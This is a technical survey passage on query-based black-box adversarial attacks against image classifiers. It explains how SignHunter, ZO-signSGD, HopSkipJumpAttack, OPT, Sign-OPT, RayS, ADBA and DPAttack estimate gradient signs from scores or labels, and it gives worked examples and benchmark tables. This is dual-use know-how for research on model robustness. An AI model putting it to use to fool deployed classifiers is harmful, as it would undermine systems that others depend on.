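queries, a bound that Vaishampayan proved in 2012. For Inception v3 this is about 14,900 queries, 18 times fewer than d. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also prove that d queries are always enough. The inner product of the guess and the true sign vector is d − 2h, so d linearly independent guesses give a system of equations with one solution. They write that their approach "guarantees" the smaller number, but a lower bound only rules out anything faster.

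A loss query is not a Hamming oracle, because the slope along a guess equals the total magnitude of the coordinates whose signs are right minus the total magnitude of those whose signs are wrong. If all the magnitudes were equal and known, the slope would determine the Hamming distance h. With the gradient (−3, 1, −0.5), a guess that gets only the sign of x₁ wrong has a slope of −1.5, while a guess that gets the signs of both x₂ and x₃ wrong has a slope of 1.5. The second guess has more wrong signs but is better for raising the loss.

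Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to convert slopes into approximate Hamming distances by sampling some of the magnitudes. On an artificial problem with 80 coordinates, an existing search method found the exact answer when all the magnitudes were equal. When the magnitudes took just two values, it stopped after 51 queries with four signs wrong. They then abandoned Hamming distances and designed SignHunter to compare losses directly.

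### How SignHunter works

SignHunter starts with an arbitrary sign vector q and measures the loss at x + εq. It then repeats one operation on smaller and smaller blocks of coordinates:

1. Flip all the signs and query the model. Keep the flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far, and undo it otherwise.
2. Do the same with the first half of the coordinates, then with the second half.
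3. Do the same with each quarter, each eighth and so on, down to single coordinates.

Every query tests a perturbation of the full permitted size, so any query may fool the model, and the attack stops as soon as one does. NES instead uses most of its queries to measure slopes close to the current input.

Suppose the loss is linear in eight coordinates, with gradient (5, 2, 3, 1, −4, −1, 2, −3). The search starts with every sign at +1. The slope in the table is the inner product of the gradient and the sign vector being tried.

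| Query | Signs flipped | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5 | starting point |
| 2 | 1–8 | −5 | undo |
| 3 | 1–4 | −17 | undo |
| 4 | 5–8 | 17 | keep |
| 5 | 1–2 | 3 | undo |
| 6 | 3–4 | 9 | undo |
| 7 | 5–6 | 7 | undo |
| 8 | 7–8 | 15 | undo |
| 9–14 | 1 to 6, one at a time | 7 to 15 | undo |
| 15 | 7 | 21 | keep |
| 16 | 8 | 15 | undo |

After four queries, seven of the eight signs are right and the slope is 17 out of a possible 21. The other twelve queries correct the one remaining sign. Flipping single coordinates from the start would have found the whole sign vector in nine queries. SignHunter is therefore slower to find all the signs, but it can make large gains early.

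The slope after each round depends on how the gradient's signs are distributed within the blocks. With a start of all +1, it equals the sum of the absolute values of the block totals. In the example, the halves have totals of 11 and −6, which gives 17. A block adds nearly its full magnitude if its entries mostly share a sign, but much less if its positive and negative entries cancel. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe each decision as a majority vote weighted by magnitude. In the best case, when all the magnitudes are equal and the starting guess is right on exactly the first half of the coordinates, three queries are enough to find every sign, even with thousands of coordinates.

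By the end of its last round, SignHunter has flipped each coordinate individually. If finite differences rank the directions correctly, it is then guaranteed to have found every coordinate's correct sign and to be at least as effective as FGSM. Completing all the rounds takes roughly 2d queries, about twice as many as forward differences need to estimate the entire gradient, so the case for SignHunter depends on how well it performs when stopped early.

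### SignHunter's results in 2019

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran untargeted attacks on models with no special defences, using 1,000 images from each dataset and at most 10,000 queries per image. They compared SignHunter with NES, ZO-signSGD and the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues. ZO-signSGD takes the sign of an estimated gradient, and the bandit attack exploits regularities in image gradients. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean number of queries for successful attacks.

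| Dataset and norm | SignHunter | Bandit attack | NES | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0%, 11 | 68%, 328 | 63%, 235 | 63%, 157 |
| MNIST, l2 | 4%, 1,064 | 59%, 673 | 63%, 361 | 75%, 881 |
| CIFAR10, l-infinity | 7%, 121 | 95%, 432 | 37%, 313 | 37%, 161 |
| CIFAR10, l2 | 21%, 692 | 39%, 1,202 | 67%, 497 | 80%, 528 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 2%, 579 | 7%, 1,010 | 26%, 1,536 | 23%, 1,055 |
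| ImageNet, l2 | 23%, 1,986 | 11%, 1,636 | 42%, 1,394 | 52%, 931 |

The MNIST result under an l-infinity limit drew the most attention. *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, the published version of the work by O'Reilly and Al-Dujaili, reports an average of 12 queries.

Twelve queries are too few to reveal 784 signs, and by the twelfth, SignHunter is still flipping blocks of 98 pixels. After 579 queries on ImageNet, it has only just begun flipping blocks of 524 colour values, each more than half a row of the picture if the values are listed row by row. These attacks succeeded long before SignHunter could have determined the full sign vector, because it found a coarse pattern of blocks that raised the loss enough. Tests of FGSM with deliberately corrupted signs also suggest that an attack can succeed even when many signs are wrong.

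SignHunter can beat FGSM, the white-box method it approximates. On CIFAR10 under an l2 limit, FGSM failed on 32% of images and SignHunter on 21%. One reason may be that SignHunter measures the loss at the full perturbation, while FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image. After each search, SignHunter also starts another from the altered image, much as PGD recomputes the gradient after each step.

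The comparison with the other black-box attacks is less reliable. SignHunter has no settings to tune, but the other attacks do, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly chose those settings using an artificial, well-behaved loss function rather than the networks under attack. The bandit attack failed on 95% of the small CIFAR10 images but only 7% of the much larger ImageNet ones, which looks more like a result of poor tuning than a real weakness. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly invited other researchers to supply better settings.

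On ImageNet under an l2 limit, the bandit attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter at any success rate above about 35%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, SignHunter used about 3,830 queries per image and the bandit attack about 2,560. As the cosine formula suggests, this is because SignHunter has to spread the permitted length evenly over all the coordinates. An l2 limit of 3 on MNIST therefore allows it to change each pixel by about 0.1, while NES could use the same length to change ten pixels by 0.9 each. On ImageNet, the l2 limit of 5 allowed SignHunter to change each colour value by about 0.01, a fifth of what the l-infinity limit allowed.

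SignHunter also did well against models hardened by adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples. In two public challenges set by Mądry and colleagues, it had 5,000 queries per image under an l-infinity limit. It reduced the CIFAR10 model's accuracy to 47.16%, while the best earlier submission had reached 63.39%. Those submissions had never queried the target, so white-box PGD, which reached 45.71%, is a fairer comparison. On MNIST, SignHunter reduced accuracy to 91.47% and white-box PGD reduced it to 89.71%. Using only scores, SignHunter came within two percentage points of an attack with exact gradients in both challenges. Against an ImageNet model trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, it raised the error rate from 26.73% on clean images to 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000.

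### ZO-signSGD

ZO-signSGD, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, estimates a gradient afresh at every step and then takes its sign. For an attack loss that the attacker wants to minimise, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η · sign(ĝₖ)

where η is the step size and ĝₖ is the average of forward differences along random directions. SignHunter uses each answer to choose its next query, while ZO-signSGD draws its directions at random.

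Liu and colleagues argue for signs mainly because estimates from queries are noisy, and a sign limits the damage that one bad coordinate can do. Suppose an error of −100 in the second coordinate turns the gradient (−3, 1, −0.5) into (−3, −99, −0.5). This estimate has a cosine similarity of −0.28 with the true gradient, so following it lowers the loss. Its sign vector, (−1, −1, −1), has one wrong entry and a cosine similarity of 0.45. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on a simple quadratic with heavy noise in one coordinate, and sign methods converged much faster than plain gradient steps.

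Liu and colleagues also prove that ZO-signSGD needs about √d times as many iterations as the same method with real gradients. In the worst case, it reaches only the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero. Using more random directions per step makes that neighbourhood smaller.

They tested it as an attack on one image from each class of MNIST and CIFAR10, using about ten queries per iteration. ZO-SGD is the same method without taking the sign. The voting version estimates every sign separately from each direction and takes the majority. The table shows the mean number of iterations before the first success and the l2 norm of the perturbation at that point.

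| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 103, norm 2.381 | 250, norm 0.208 |
| ZO-SGD | 184, norm 2.345 | 302, norm 0.177 |
| ZO-signSGD with voting | 151, norm 2.418 | 389, norm 0.219 |
| NES with signs | 227, norm 2.488 | 363, norm 0.235 |

Sign steps fooled the models sooner, but their perturbations were 1.5% longer on MNIST and 18% longer on CIFAR10. The test used ten images per dataset, so the exact percentages mean little. Liu and colleagues expected this pattern because their theory predicts that sign steps quickly reach a moderately accurate solution.

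The voting version uses both kinds of sign. Each direction u with measured slope s contributes the vote sign(s) · sign(u), so its measurement supplies only one bit, and the votes combine into an estimate of the sign vector. This version took about 50% more iterations than ZO-signSGD. Discarding the sizes of the slopes therefore slowed the attack, even though both methods used only signs to update the input.

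An attacker can also do well without estimating a gradient. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) compared ZO-signSGD with Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. Under an l-infinity limit on three ImageNet models, ZO-signSGD failed on 2.2% to 10.6% of images and averaged 687 to 927 queries, while Square Attack failed on at most 0.5% and averaged 31 to 217. SignHunter's early rounds similarly change large blocks and keep the changes that help. The Sign Flip Attack of *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks* searches over signs using only the model's predicted labels.

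### The case against signs

Critics of sign steps object that they distort the gradient's direction. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, point out that a sign step in two dimensions can go in only eight directions, counting those in which one coordinate stays still. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a gradient (0.5, 0.1), whose sign vector is 33.7 degrees away from it. When the dimension d is higher, a sign step has at least 2^d possible directions, but its angle to the gradient can be wider, so the cosine similarity is more informative than the number of directions.

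Sign steps of a fixed size can also oscillate around a minimum. If a coordinate is 0.004 from its best value and the step is 0.01, the next move overshoots by 0.006, and the one after that returns the coordinate to where it began. A gradient step would shrink as the slope flattened. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw this oscillation when they used SignHunter to minimise ‖x − x*‖², a quadratic with its minimum at x*. With many coordinates and few iterations, SignHunter was far faster than NES and ZO-signSGD, but it later stopped improving because it always moved every coordinate by the full step.

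Sign methods may also seem fast partly because they take longer steps. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) ran 1,000 targeted white-box attacks on a ResNet-50. When they multiplied the gradient and its sign vector by the same constant, the sign version took 80 iterations on average to change the prediction and the gradient version took 114, but the sign version added much more perturbation at each iteration. When they made the total absolute change per step equal, the sign version took 116 iterations and the gradient version took 55. Liu and colleagues gave ZO-SGD and ZO-signSGD the same step-size setting, so their comparison may have the same flaw.

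However, equalising the total absolute change itself puts signs at a disadvantage. For a linear loss, the gain from a sign step of that size is the gain from a gradient step multiplied by the square of the cosine similarity between the two steps. If the gradient's entries are Gaussian, this factor is 0.64, so 55 iterations would become about 86 even if every sign were right. The sign version also produced much smaller perturbations in the l-infinity norm, the norm for which sign steps are best.

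### Putting the magnitudes back

Sign steps are optimal under an l-infinity limit when the attacker takes only one step, but PGD takes many, and the limit applies only to the total change. A step can therefore move a coordinate with a steep slope further than the others, as long as that coordinate ends within ε of its original value. The alternatives to sign steps take advantage of this.

Cheng and colleagues propose two of them. The simpler one rescales the gradient to the length of the sign vector:

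step = α · (√d / ‖g‖₂) · g

The attacker then cuts back any coordinate that exceeds the overall limit. Before any coordinate is cut back, the step has the same l2 length as a sign step and points exactly along the gradient, so under a linear loss it gains 1/0.80, or 1.25, times as much as the sign step in the Gaussian case. In the other version, a setting K controls how much the attacker magnifies the gradient. A larger multiple moves the input further but also pushes more coordinates past the limit, and cutting them back distorts the direction.

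Cheng and colleagues tested the rescaled gradient and the adjustable version by making adversarial examples with one ImageNet model's gradients and sending them to other models. Examples made on Inception v3 with ten sign steps fooled Inception v4 in 29.4% of cases, compared with 41.9% for the rescaled gradient and 48.7% for the adjustable version. Averaged over all pairs of normally trained models, rescaling gained 9.8 percentage points and the adjustable version gained 18.7. When the attack also averaged gradients over past steps, rescaling gave no noticeable gain and the adjustable version gained 3.3 points. Cheng and colleagues chose K by testing values against some of the same target models, so the larger gains may be overstated.

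Yuan and colleagues multiply the gradient by a fixed number, which they chose on separate images. In one ImageNet test, the success rate of adversarial examples made on Inception-ResNet v2 rose from 86.5% to 88.6% against Inception v3, while the average change to a colour value fell from 10.3 to 8.9 on a scale of 255. On CIFAR10, targeted attacks succeeded about 10 percentage points more often, with slightly smaller perturbations. Yuan and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the multiplier for each image and step.

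These experiments used exact gradients from a model the attacker holds. With an estimate from a few hundred queries, the magnitudes are mostly noise, and keeping them could make the attack less effective. An attacker can compromise by averaging estimates over time. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) introduces a zeroth-order method that uses a running average of gradient estimates and divides each coordinate by a measure of its typical size. A coordinate whose estimates stay consistent moves by a nearly constant amount, as in a sign step, while one whose estimates keep changing sign hardly moves. In tests against six other zeroth-order methods, ZO-AdaMM was the fastest to reach successful attacks with the smallest perturbations.

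## How can a gradient be estimated when the model returns only a label?

A hard-label attacker cannot compute a loss from probabilities, so it cannot use the finite differences that every score-based estimator relies on. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) show in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that if the attacker uses the label instead, the loss takes only two values, so a small step almost always gives an estimated slope of zero. If the step crosses the decision boundary, the loss jumps, and dividing the jump by the step size δ gives a number that depends on δ and not on any slope.

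Near the boundary the label becomes useful, because it gives the sign of the margin S. Write φ(x) for that sign, +1 if the attack succeeds at x and −1 otherwise. At a boundary point S(x) = 0, so Taylor's theorem leaves

S(x + δu) ≈ δ⟨∇S(x), u⟩

and φ(x + δu) is the sign of ⟨∇S(x), u⟩. This is a one-bit answer about the direction u. The gradient in question belongs to the margin at the boundary point, which may be some way from the original input. If two classes share nearly all the probability there, the margin and the loss have parallel gradients.

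To find a boundary point, the attacker starts with an input that already fools the model. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can mix more and more random noise into the original picture until the label changes, and for a targeted attack, any picture of the target class works. The attacker then queries the midpoint between this input and the original, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the interval about a thousandfold.

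*GuidedRay* (2026) groups attacks by what they do next. Some estimate the boundary around a point, some optimise a search direction, and others exploit the boundary's geometry. Some of the geometric attacks, including SurFree, estimate no gradient.

### The boundary's normal: HopSkipJumpAttack

Boundary Attack, an early hard-label method, walks along the boundary at random. It proposes a small step, keeps it if the model is still fooled and discards it otherwise. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJumpAttack, or HSJA, to learn from the discarded steps too. At a boundary point x it draws B random vectors u of length 1, queries the model at x + δu for each, and computes

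ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Directions that fool the model count as they are, and the others count reversed.

To see why this average points along the gradient, split u into two parts. One part lies along the boundary's normal n, which is the gradient scaled to length 1, and has size a = ⟨u, n⟩. The other part, w, is perpendicular to n. The answer is the sign of a, so the query contributes

sign(a) · u = |a| · n + sign(a) · w

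The first term always points along the gradient. The second is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its average approaches zero as the number of queries grows. In high dimensions this takes many queries, because |a| is tiny compared with the length of w.

As an example, suppose a classifier has two input coordinates and the margin S = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The point (0.3, 0.4) is on the boundary, and the gradient is (2, 1). The attacker tries eight directions with δ = 0.01. The last column shows the results of the same test from (0.306, 0.403), a point slightly inside the adversarial region, where S = 0.015.

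| Direction u | ⟨(2, 1), u⟩ | Answer from the boundary | Answer from slightly inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | +1 | +1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | +1 | +1 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | −1 | +1 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 | −1 | +1 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.2 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, −1) | −1.0 | −1 | +1 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | +1 | +1 |

From the boundary, the signed average is (0.55, 0.15), which has cosine similarity 0.98 with the true gradient. An attacker who could see the model's scores could weight each direction by its slope and reach 0.998. From the second point, seven of the eight answers are the same, so the average becomes (0.2, 0.25) and the similarity drops to 0.91.

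### How close to the boundary?

In the example, the starting point was two-thirds of δ from the boundary, and the estimate still worked. In high dimensions, the starting point must be much closer. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, and a random vector of length 1 in that many dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/388 along any given direction. A random step of length δ therefore typically moves the input towards or away from the boundary by about δ/388. If the starting point is δ/100 from the boundary, only about one step in 19,000 crosses it. An attacker who makes 100 queries from there will almost certainly get the same label every time.

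A larger δ would cross more often, but it lets the boundary's curvature distort the answers. Chen and colleagues prove that at a boundary point

cos(E[ĝ], ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where L limits how fast the gradient of S changes per unit of distance. The expected estimate therefore points exactly along the gradient as δ goes to zero, although an actual estimate from B queries still has random error. For the bound to stay the same as d grows, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

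HSJA balances these demands by tying both settings to D, the distance from the original picture to the adversarial input where the binary search begins. Under the l2 norm, it sets δ = D/d and searches until the remaining interval is D/d^1.5, which takes 26 queries for the picture above. That interval equals how far a random step typically moves towards or away from the boundary, so in the worst case about 84% of the answers are +1.

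### Subtracting the mean answer

When most answers are +1, the signed average is mostly an average of the random vectors themselves, whose sum points nowhere in particular. HSJA corrects for this by subtracting the mean answer φ̄:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

With 84 positive answers out of 100, φ̄ is 0.68. Each positive answer then has weight 0.32 and each negative one −1.68, so each of the rarer answers counts for more. The result is proportional to the average of the directions that fooled the model minus the average of those that did not. If all the answers agree, the estimate is zero, which is appropriate because the labels are the same for every direction.

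In the two-dimensional example, φ̄ is 0.75 at the second point. Subtracting it changes the estimate to (0.23, 0.2) and raises the cosine similarity from 0.91 to 0.97. Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction reduces the variance when the expected answer differs from zero by roughly 1/√B or more. For 100 queries, that threshold is a split of about 55 to 45.

HSJA uses 100 queries for its first estimate and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the iteration count. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses the same signed average, but adds the random vectors to an image generator's internal representation instead of to the pixels.

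### The boundary distance as a function: OPT

OPT, the attack of Cheng and colleagues, replaces the unusable loss with a different function. For a direction θ from the original input x₀, let r(θ) be the boundary distance along θ. The attacker cannot see r(θ) in a single answer but can measure it to any precision by binary search. Unlike the label, r usually changes smoothly as θ turns, so the attacker can estimate its gradient with the random-direction formula from the score-based setting:

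∇r(θ) ≈ (1/B) Σ u_b · (r(θ + βu_b) − r(θ)) / β

The attacker moves θ against this gradient to find a direction in which the boundary is closer. Cheng and colleagues used β = 0.005 and averaged over 20 directions. Because the method needs only labels from the model, it also works on classifiers built from decision trees, which have no gradient to estimate. Cheng and colleagues fooled one such classifier with imperceptible changes within 30,000 queries.

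The gradient of r is closely related to the boundary's normal. If the boundary is flat and θ has length 1, the distance is r(θ) = D₀/⟨n, θ⟩, where D₀ is the shortest distance to the boundary. Differentiating gives

∇r(θ) = −(D₀/c²) · (n − cθ), with c = ⟨n, θ⟩

The vector n − cθ is the part of the normal perpendicular to θ, so moving against ∇r turns the ray towards the normal. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that ∇r is proportional to the gradient of the margin with respect to θ at a fixed distance from x₀. OPT and HSJA thus estimate almost the same vector.

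OPT uses many more queries for each direction. A binary search takes ten or more queries, so measuring 21 distances takes over 200 and gives slopes along only 20 directions. On ImageNet, OPT reached a mean l2 norm of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for Boundary Attack after about 123,000 and 1.94 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. In the HSJA tests on a ResNet-50, the median l2 norm after 1,000 queries was 9.75 for HSJA and 33.60 for OPT.

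### One query per direction: Sign-OPT

*Sign-OPT* keeps OPT's function but determines only whether the distance rises or falls. The attacker already knows r(θ), so to test the direction θ + εu, they query the model once at that distance along it. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is nearer in the new direction and the distance has fallen. If the label is still correct, the distance has risen.

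Suppose the original input to the two-coordinate classifier is (0, 0), where S = −1, and the current direction is (1, 0). The boundary distance is 0.5. The attacker then tries the direction (1, 0.1). At a distance of 0.5 in that direction, the input is about (0.498, 0.050) and S is about 0.045, so the label has changed and the boundary must be closer than before. OPT would then find the new distance, 0.479, and divide the change by 0.1 to get a slope of −0.21. Sign-OPT stops after the first query and records only the sign of the change, −1.

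The estimate is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its recorded sign:

ĝ = Σ sign(r(θ + εu_b) − r(θ)) · u_b

Apart from scale, Sign-OPT's estimate is HSJA's average with the sign convention reversed, because +1 here means that the distance has grown. HSJA's test inputs can lie in any direction from the boundary point, while Sign-OPT's all lie at the same distance from the original. After each estimate, Sign-OPT moves θ and measures the new distance by binary search.

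With about 200 queries, Sign-OPT gets the signs of the slopes along 200 directions, a common setting, whereas OPT gets precise slopes along 20. Sign-OPT consistently needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than OPT. Ma and colleagues object that using signs significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate, which is true for a fixed set of directions, but attackers need to limit queries. Compared with HSJA, Sign-OPT was slightly slower at first and ended with slightly smaller perturbations.

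The theory behind Sign-OPT is weaker than these results. Its convergence theorem bounds the expected length of ∇r by a quantity of order √(d/T) + d/√B, where T is the number of updates. The second term doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer. Making it small would take on the order of d² directions per update, or more than 20 billion for an ImageNet picture, so the support for using 200 comes from experiments.

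### Fitting a plane to the answers

Adding up signed directions is not the only way to use the answers. Each answer y_b says which side of a plane through the origin the direction u_b lies on, and the gradient is perpendicular to that plane. A variant called SVM-OPT fits the plane with a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points. It finds the shortest vector z for which

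y_b · ⟨z, u_b⟩ ≥ 1 for every b

For the eight answers from the boundary in the table above, z is (3, 1). Its cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.99, slightly higher than the signed average's 0.98.

Sign-OPT reports that the two versions performed similarly in experiments. The high dimension of the input probably explains this. If all the directions are perpendicular and have the same length, the shortest z is exactly the signed sum, up to scale, and a few hundred random directions in 150,528 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For the same reason, least squares gave almost no improvement over NES in the score-based setting.

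### Searching over sign vectors: RayS

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches directly for a sign vector instead of estimating the gradient. Earlier experiments had found that under an l-infinity limit, PGD mostly ends with every coordinate moved by the full amount, as FGSM does. RayS therefore considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, and looks for the one along which the decision boundary is closest.

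RayS starts from a vector of all +1 and flips smaller and smaller blocks of signs, as SignHunter does, but compares boundary distances instead of losses. After each flip, it queries the model once at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the model still classifies the input correctly, the flip cannot have brought the boundary closer, so RayS undoes it. If the model misclassifies the input, RayS keeps the flip and finds the new distance by binary search. Sign-OPT uses the same single-query test, as Chen and Gu note, but RayS accepts or rejects a direction based on that one answer and never averages answers.

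The eight-coordinate gradient that illustrated SignHunter, (5, 2, 3, 1, −4, −1, 2, −3), shows how many more queries an attack can need when it sees only labels. Suppose the loss must rise by 0.85 to change the label. With all signs at +1, the slope is 5, so the boundary is 0.85/5 = 0.17 away in the l-infinity norm. Flipping coordinates 5 to 8 raises the slope to 17 and shortens the distance to 0.05. Flipping coordinate 7 back, much later, shortens it to 0.04. The other 13 flips fail. Testing each of the 15 flips takes one query, and if every binary search takes ten, measuring the starting distance and the two shorter distances takes another 30. The total is 45 queries, compared with 16 for SignHunter, which followed the same path using scores.

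Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, the version that flips one coordinate at a time ends at a local optimum, where no single flip brings the boundary closer. If the boundary is flat, this optimum is the gradient sign vector, because correcting any wrong sign shortens the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is curved, the theorem doesn't relate the optimum to the gradient, and a better direction may differ from the optimum in many signs.

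### Comparing directions without measuring them: ADBA

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) removes most of the binary searches. The attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, and tests both at the same distance. If only one fools the model, the boundary is nearer in that direction, so the attack adopts it. If both fool the model, the attack tries a shorter distance, and if both then fail, it tries a longer one, until only one succeeds.

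Suppose the best distance so far is 0.17 and the two candidates' true distances are 0.05 and 0.10. Both fool the model at 0.17, but only the first does at 0.085, so ADBA adopts it after four queries. ADBA records its distance as 0.085, which is 0.035 too long but accurate enough to choose between the two.

The expected number of queries is also four. If the test distance is the median boundary distance, each candidate has an even chance of fooling the model there. The two answers then differ half the time, so the attack needs two attempts on average, with two queries each. This calculation treats the two candidates' boundary distances as independent, which they are not, but a version that aims for the median needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round in tests on six ImageNet models. A binary search in RayS takes about ten. The median version improves the direction less per round than the version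 that tries midpoints, so it needed up to 18% more rounds, but it still used fewer queries overall.

Wang and colleagues compared six attacks, counting the two versions of ADBA separately, with a maximum of 10,000 queries per image and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. These are the results on ResNet-50, with the mean number of queries calculated over successful attacks only.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
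|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 |
| HSJA | 12.7% | 1,220 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 |
| ADBA, midpoint version | 97.9% | 769 |
| ADBA, median version | 99.3% | 686 |

The HSJA figure is hard to reconcile with earlier results, which casts some doubt on the size of the gap between RayS and the three gradient estimators. Chen and colleagues had reported a median l-infinity perturbation of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, also on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With a median of 0.017, well over half of the attacks should have succeeded at 0.05. Different network weights or attack settings may account for some of the difference. Chen and Gu also note that the gradient-estimating attacks were first designed for the l2 norm and only later extended to l-infinity, the only norm RayS supports. The comparison between RayS and ADBA is more trustworthy because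 both attacks search the same set of directions.

### Does sign flipping approximate the gradient sign?

RayS and ADBA never compute a gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that such attacks still estimate the gradient's signs, and that with enough queries they approach the FGSM direction.

Their first theorem gives the number of independent random draws after which at least one sign vector probably has a cosine similarity of ζ or more with the gradient. This number grows as e^(Cdζ²), with C at least 1. For CIFAR10 images, the formula with C = 1 gives about 15 trillion draws for an even chance of reaching a similarity of just 0.1. That is too pessimistic, since the normal approximation gives about 45 million if the gradient's entries have similar magnitudes. The theorem is also too broad, because it allows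 any ζ below 1, but no sign vector can have a similarity above ‖g‖₁/(√d·‖g‖₂). More importantly, RayS improves one vector step by step instead of drawing vectors independently, so the theorem shows how inefficient blind guessing is but reveals little about RayS.

The second theorem deals with the version of RayS that flips blocks. Liu and colleagues define a block's influence as the sum of the absolute values of its gradient entries. In round l, the selection error η_l is the gap between the influence of the block that RayS selects and the largest influence available. If q is the final sign vector and no gradient entry is larger than G, the theorem states that

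⟨sign(∇L), q⟩ ≥ (‖∇L‖₁/G) · (1 − Σ η_l/‖∇L‖₁)

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth enough for a linear approximation, that flipping a block changes the loss by at most a constant times the block's size, and that the selection errors are small. It also treats the decision boundary as locally flat to connect boundary distances to the loss.

With no selection error, the lower bound on the inner product for the eight-coordinate gradient is 21/5 = 4.2. The inner product of two sign vectors of length eight is always even, so it must be at least 6, which means at most one sign can be wrong. The guarantee is much weaker for a gradient with a few dominant entries. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 10,000 coordinates have magnitude 10 and the rest have magnitude 0.1, it ensures only that 51% of the signs are right.

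The argument depends mostly on the assumption about selection errors. As with SignHunter, positive and negative entries in a flipped block can cancel, whereas influence sums absolute values. A block with gradient entries 4 and −4 has an influence of 8, but if both signs are currently +1, flipping them changes nothing. A block with entries −1 and −1 has an influence of only 2, yet flipping it helps. The proof's claim that the change in loss increases with influence doesn't follow from the two upper bounds it is based on. Liu and colleagues call the problem gain cancellation and blame it for much of the inefficiency of RayS and ADBA, which cut the picture into equal blocks regardless of the picture's pattern. They also find that in convolutional networks the signs of the strongest 2% of gradient entries change almost from one pixel to the next, so equal blocks will nearly always mix them.

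Direct measurement supports the claim better than the theorem does. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine similarity between RayS's direction and the true gradient sign vector rose as the attack made more queries.

### Attacks with fifty queries

Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, changes both the starting vector and the blocks. It builds the starting vector from the frequency statistics of the original picture, without any queries. The blocks follow the runs of identical signs in that vector, which reduces about 150,000 coordinates to between 6,000 and 20,000 units. The table shows success rates on a ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet images with an l-infinity limit of 0.05.

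| Queries allowed | DPAttack | ADBA | RayS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 66.0% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 300 | 83.5% | 79.5% | 54.0% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 20.5% |

With 200 images, each figure could easily be off by several percentage points, but the lead at 50 queries is far larger than that. The attack also led on a large CLIP model, which matches pictures to text. With 50 queries, it succeeded on 39.5% of images, compared with 7.5% for ADBA.

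DPAttack's early successes come mainly from a good starting vector, and the search for better signs starts to help only after a few hundred queries. A version with a fixed block size fooled the ResNet-50 on 37% of images within ten queries. That is too few to recover the gradient's signs one by one, because ten one-bit answers carry almost no information about 150,528 signs. When Liu and colleagues kept the starting vector but went back to equal blocks in tests on a vision transformer, the success rate fell by only half a percentage point at 50 queries and not at all at 100. At 300 queries it fell by 11 points, from 74.5% to 63.5%.

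## How close to the true gradient does a given number of queries come?

A few hundred queries cannot determine a gradient with 150,528 entries, but an attacker can combine the answers into an estimate that is weakly aligned with the true gradient. If the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance, the expected cosine similarity between the two depends almost entirely on q, the number of directions tested, and d, the number of input coordinates.

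### The square-root law

Let g be the true gradient, scaled to length 1. The attacker picks q random directions u₁, …, u_q, each of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others, and measures the exact slope βᵢ = ⟨g, uᵢ⟩ along each. The estimate multiplies every direction by its slope and adds the results:

ĝ = Σ βᵢuᵢ

Its inner product with g is Σβᵢ² and its length is √(Σβᵢ²), so its cosine similarity to g is √(Σβᵢ²). If q equalled d, the directions would form a complete set of axes, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared slopes would add up to exactly 1. No random direction is special, so each squared slope must average 1/d. With q directions, the squared similarity therefore averages q/d, and

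cos(ĝ, g) ≈ √(q/d)

For a 224-by-224 colour image, 200 directions give a similarity of about 0.036. The estimate is then 87.9 degrees from the gradient, nearly a right angle. Doubling the similarity takes four times as many directions.

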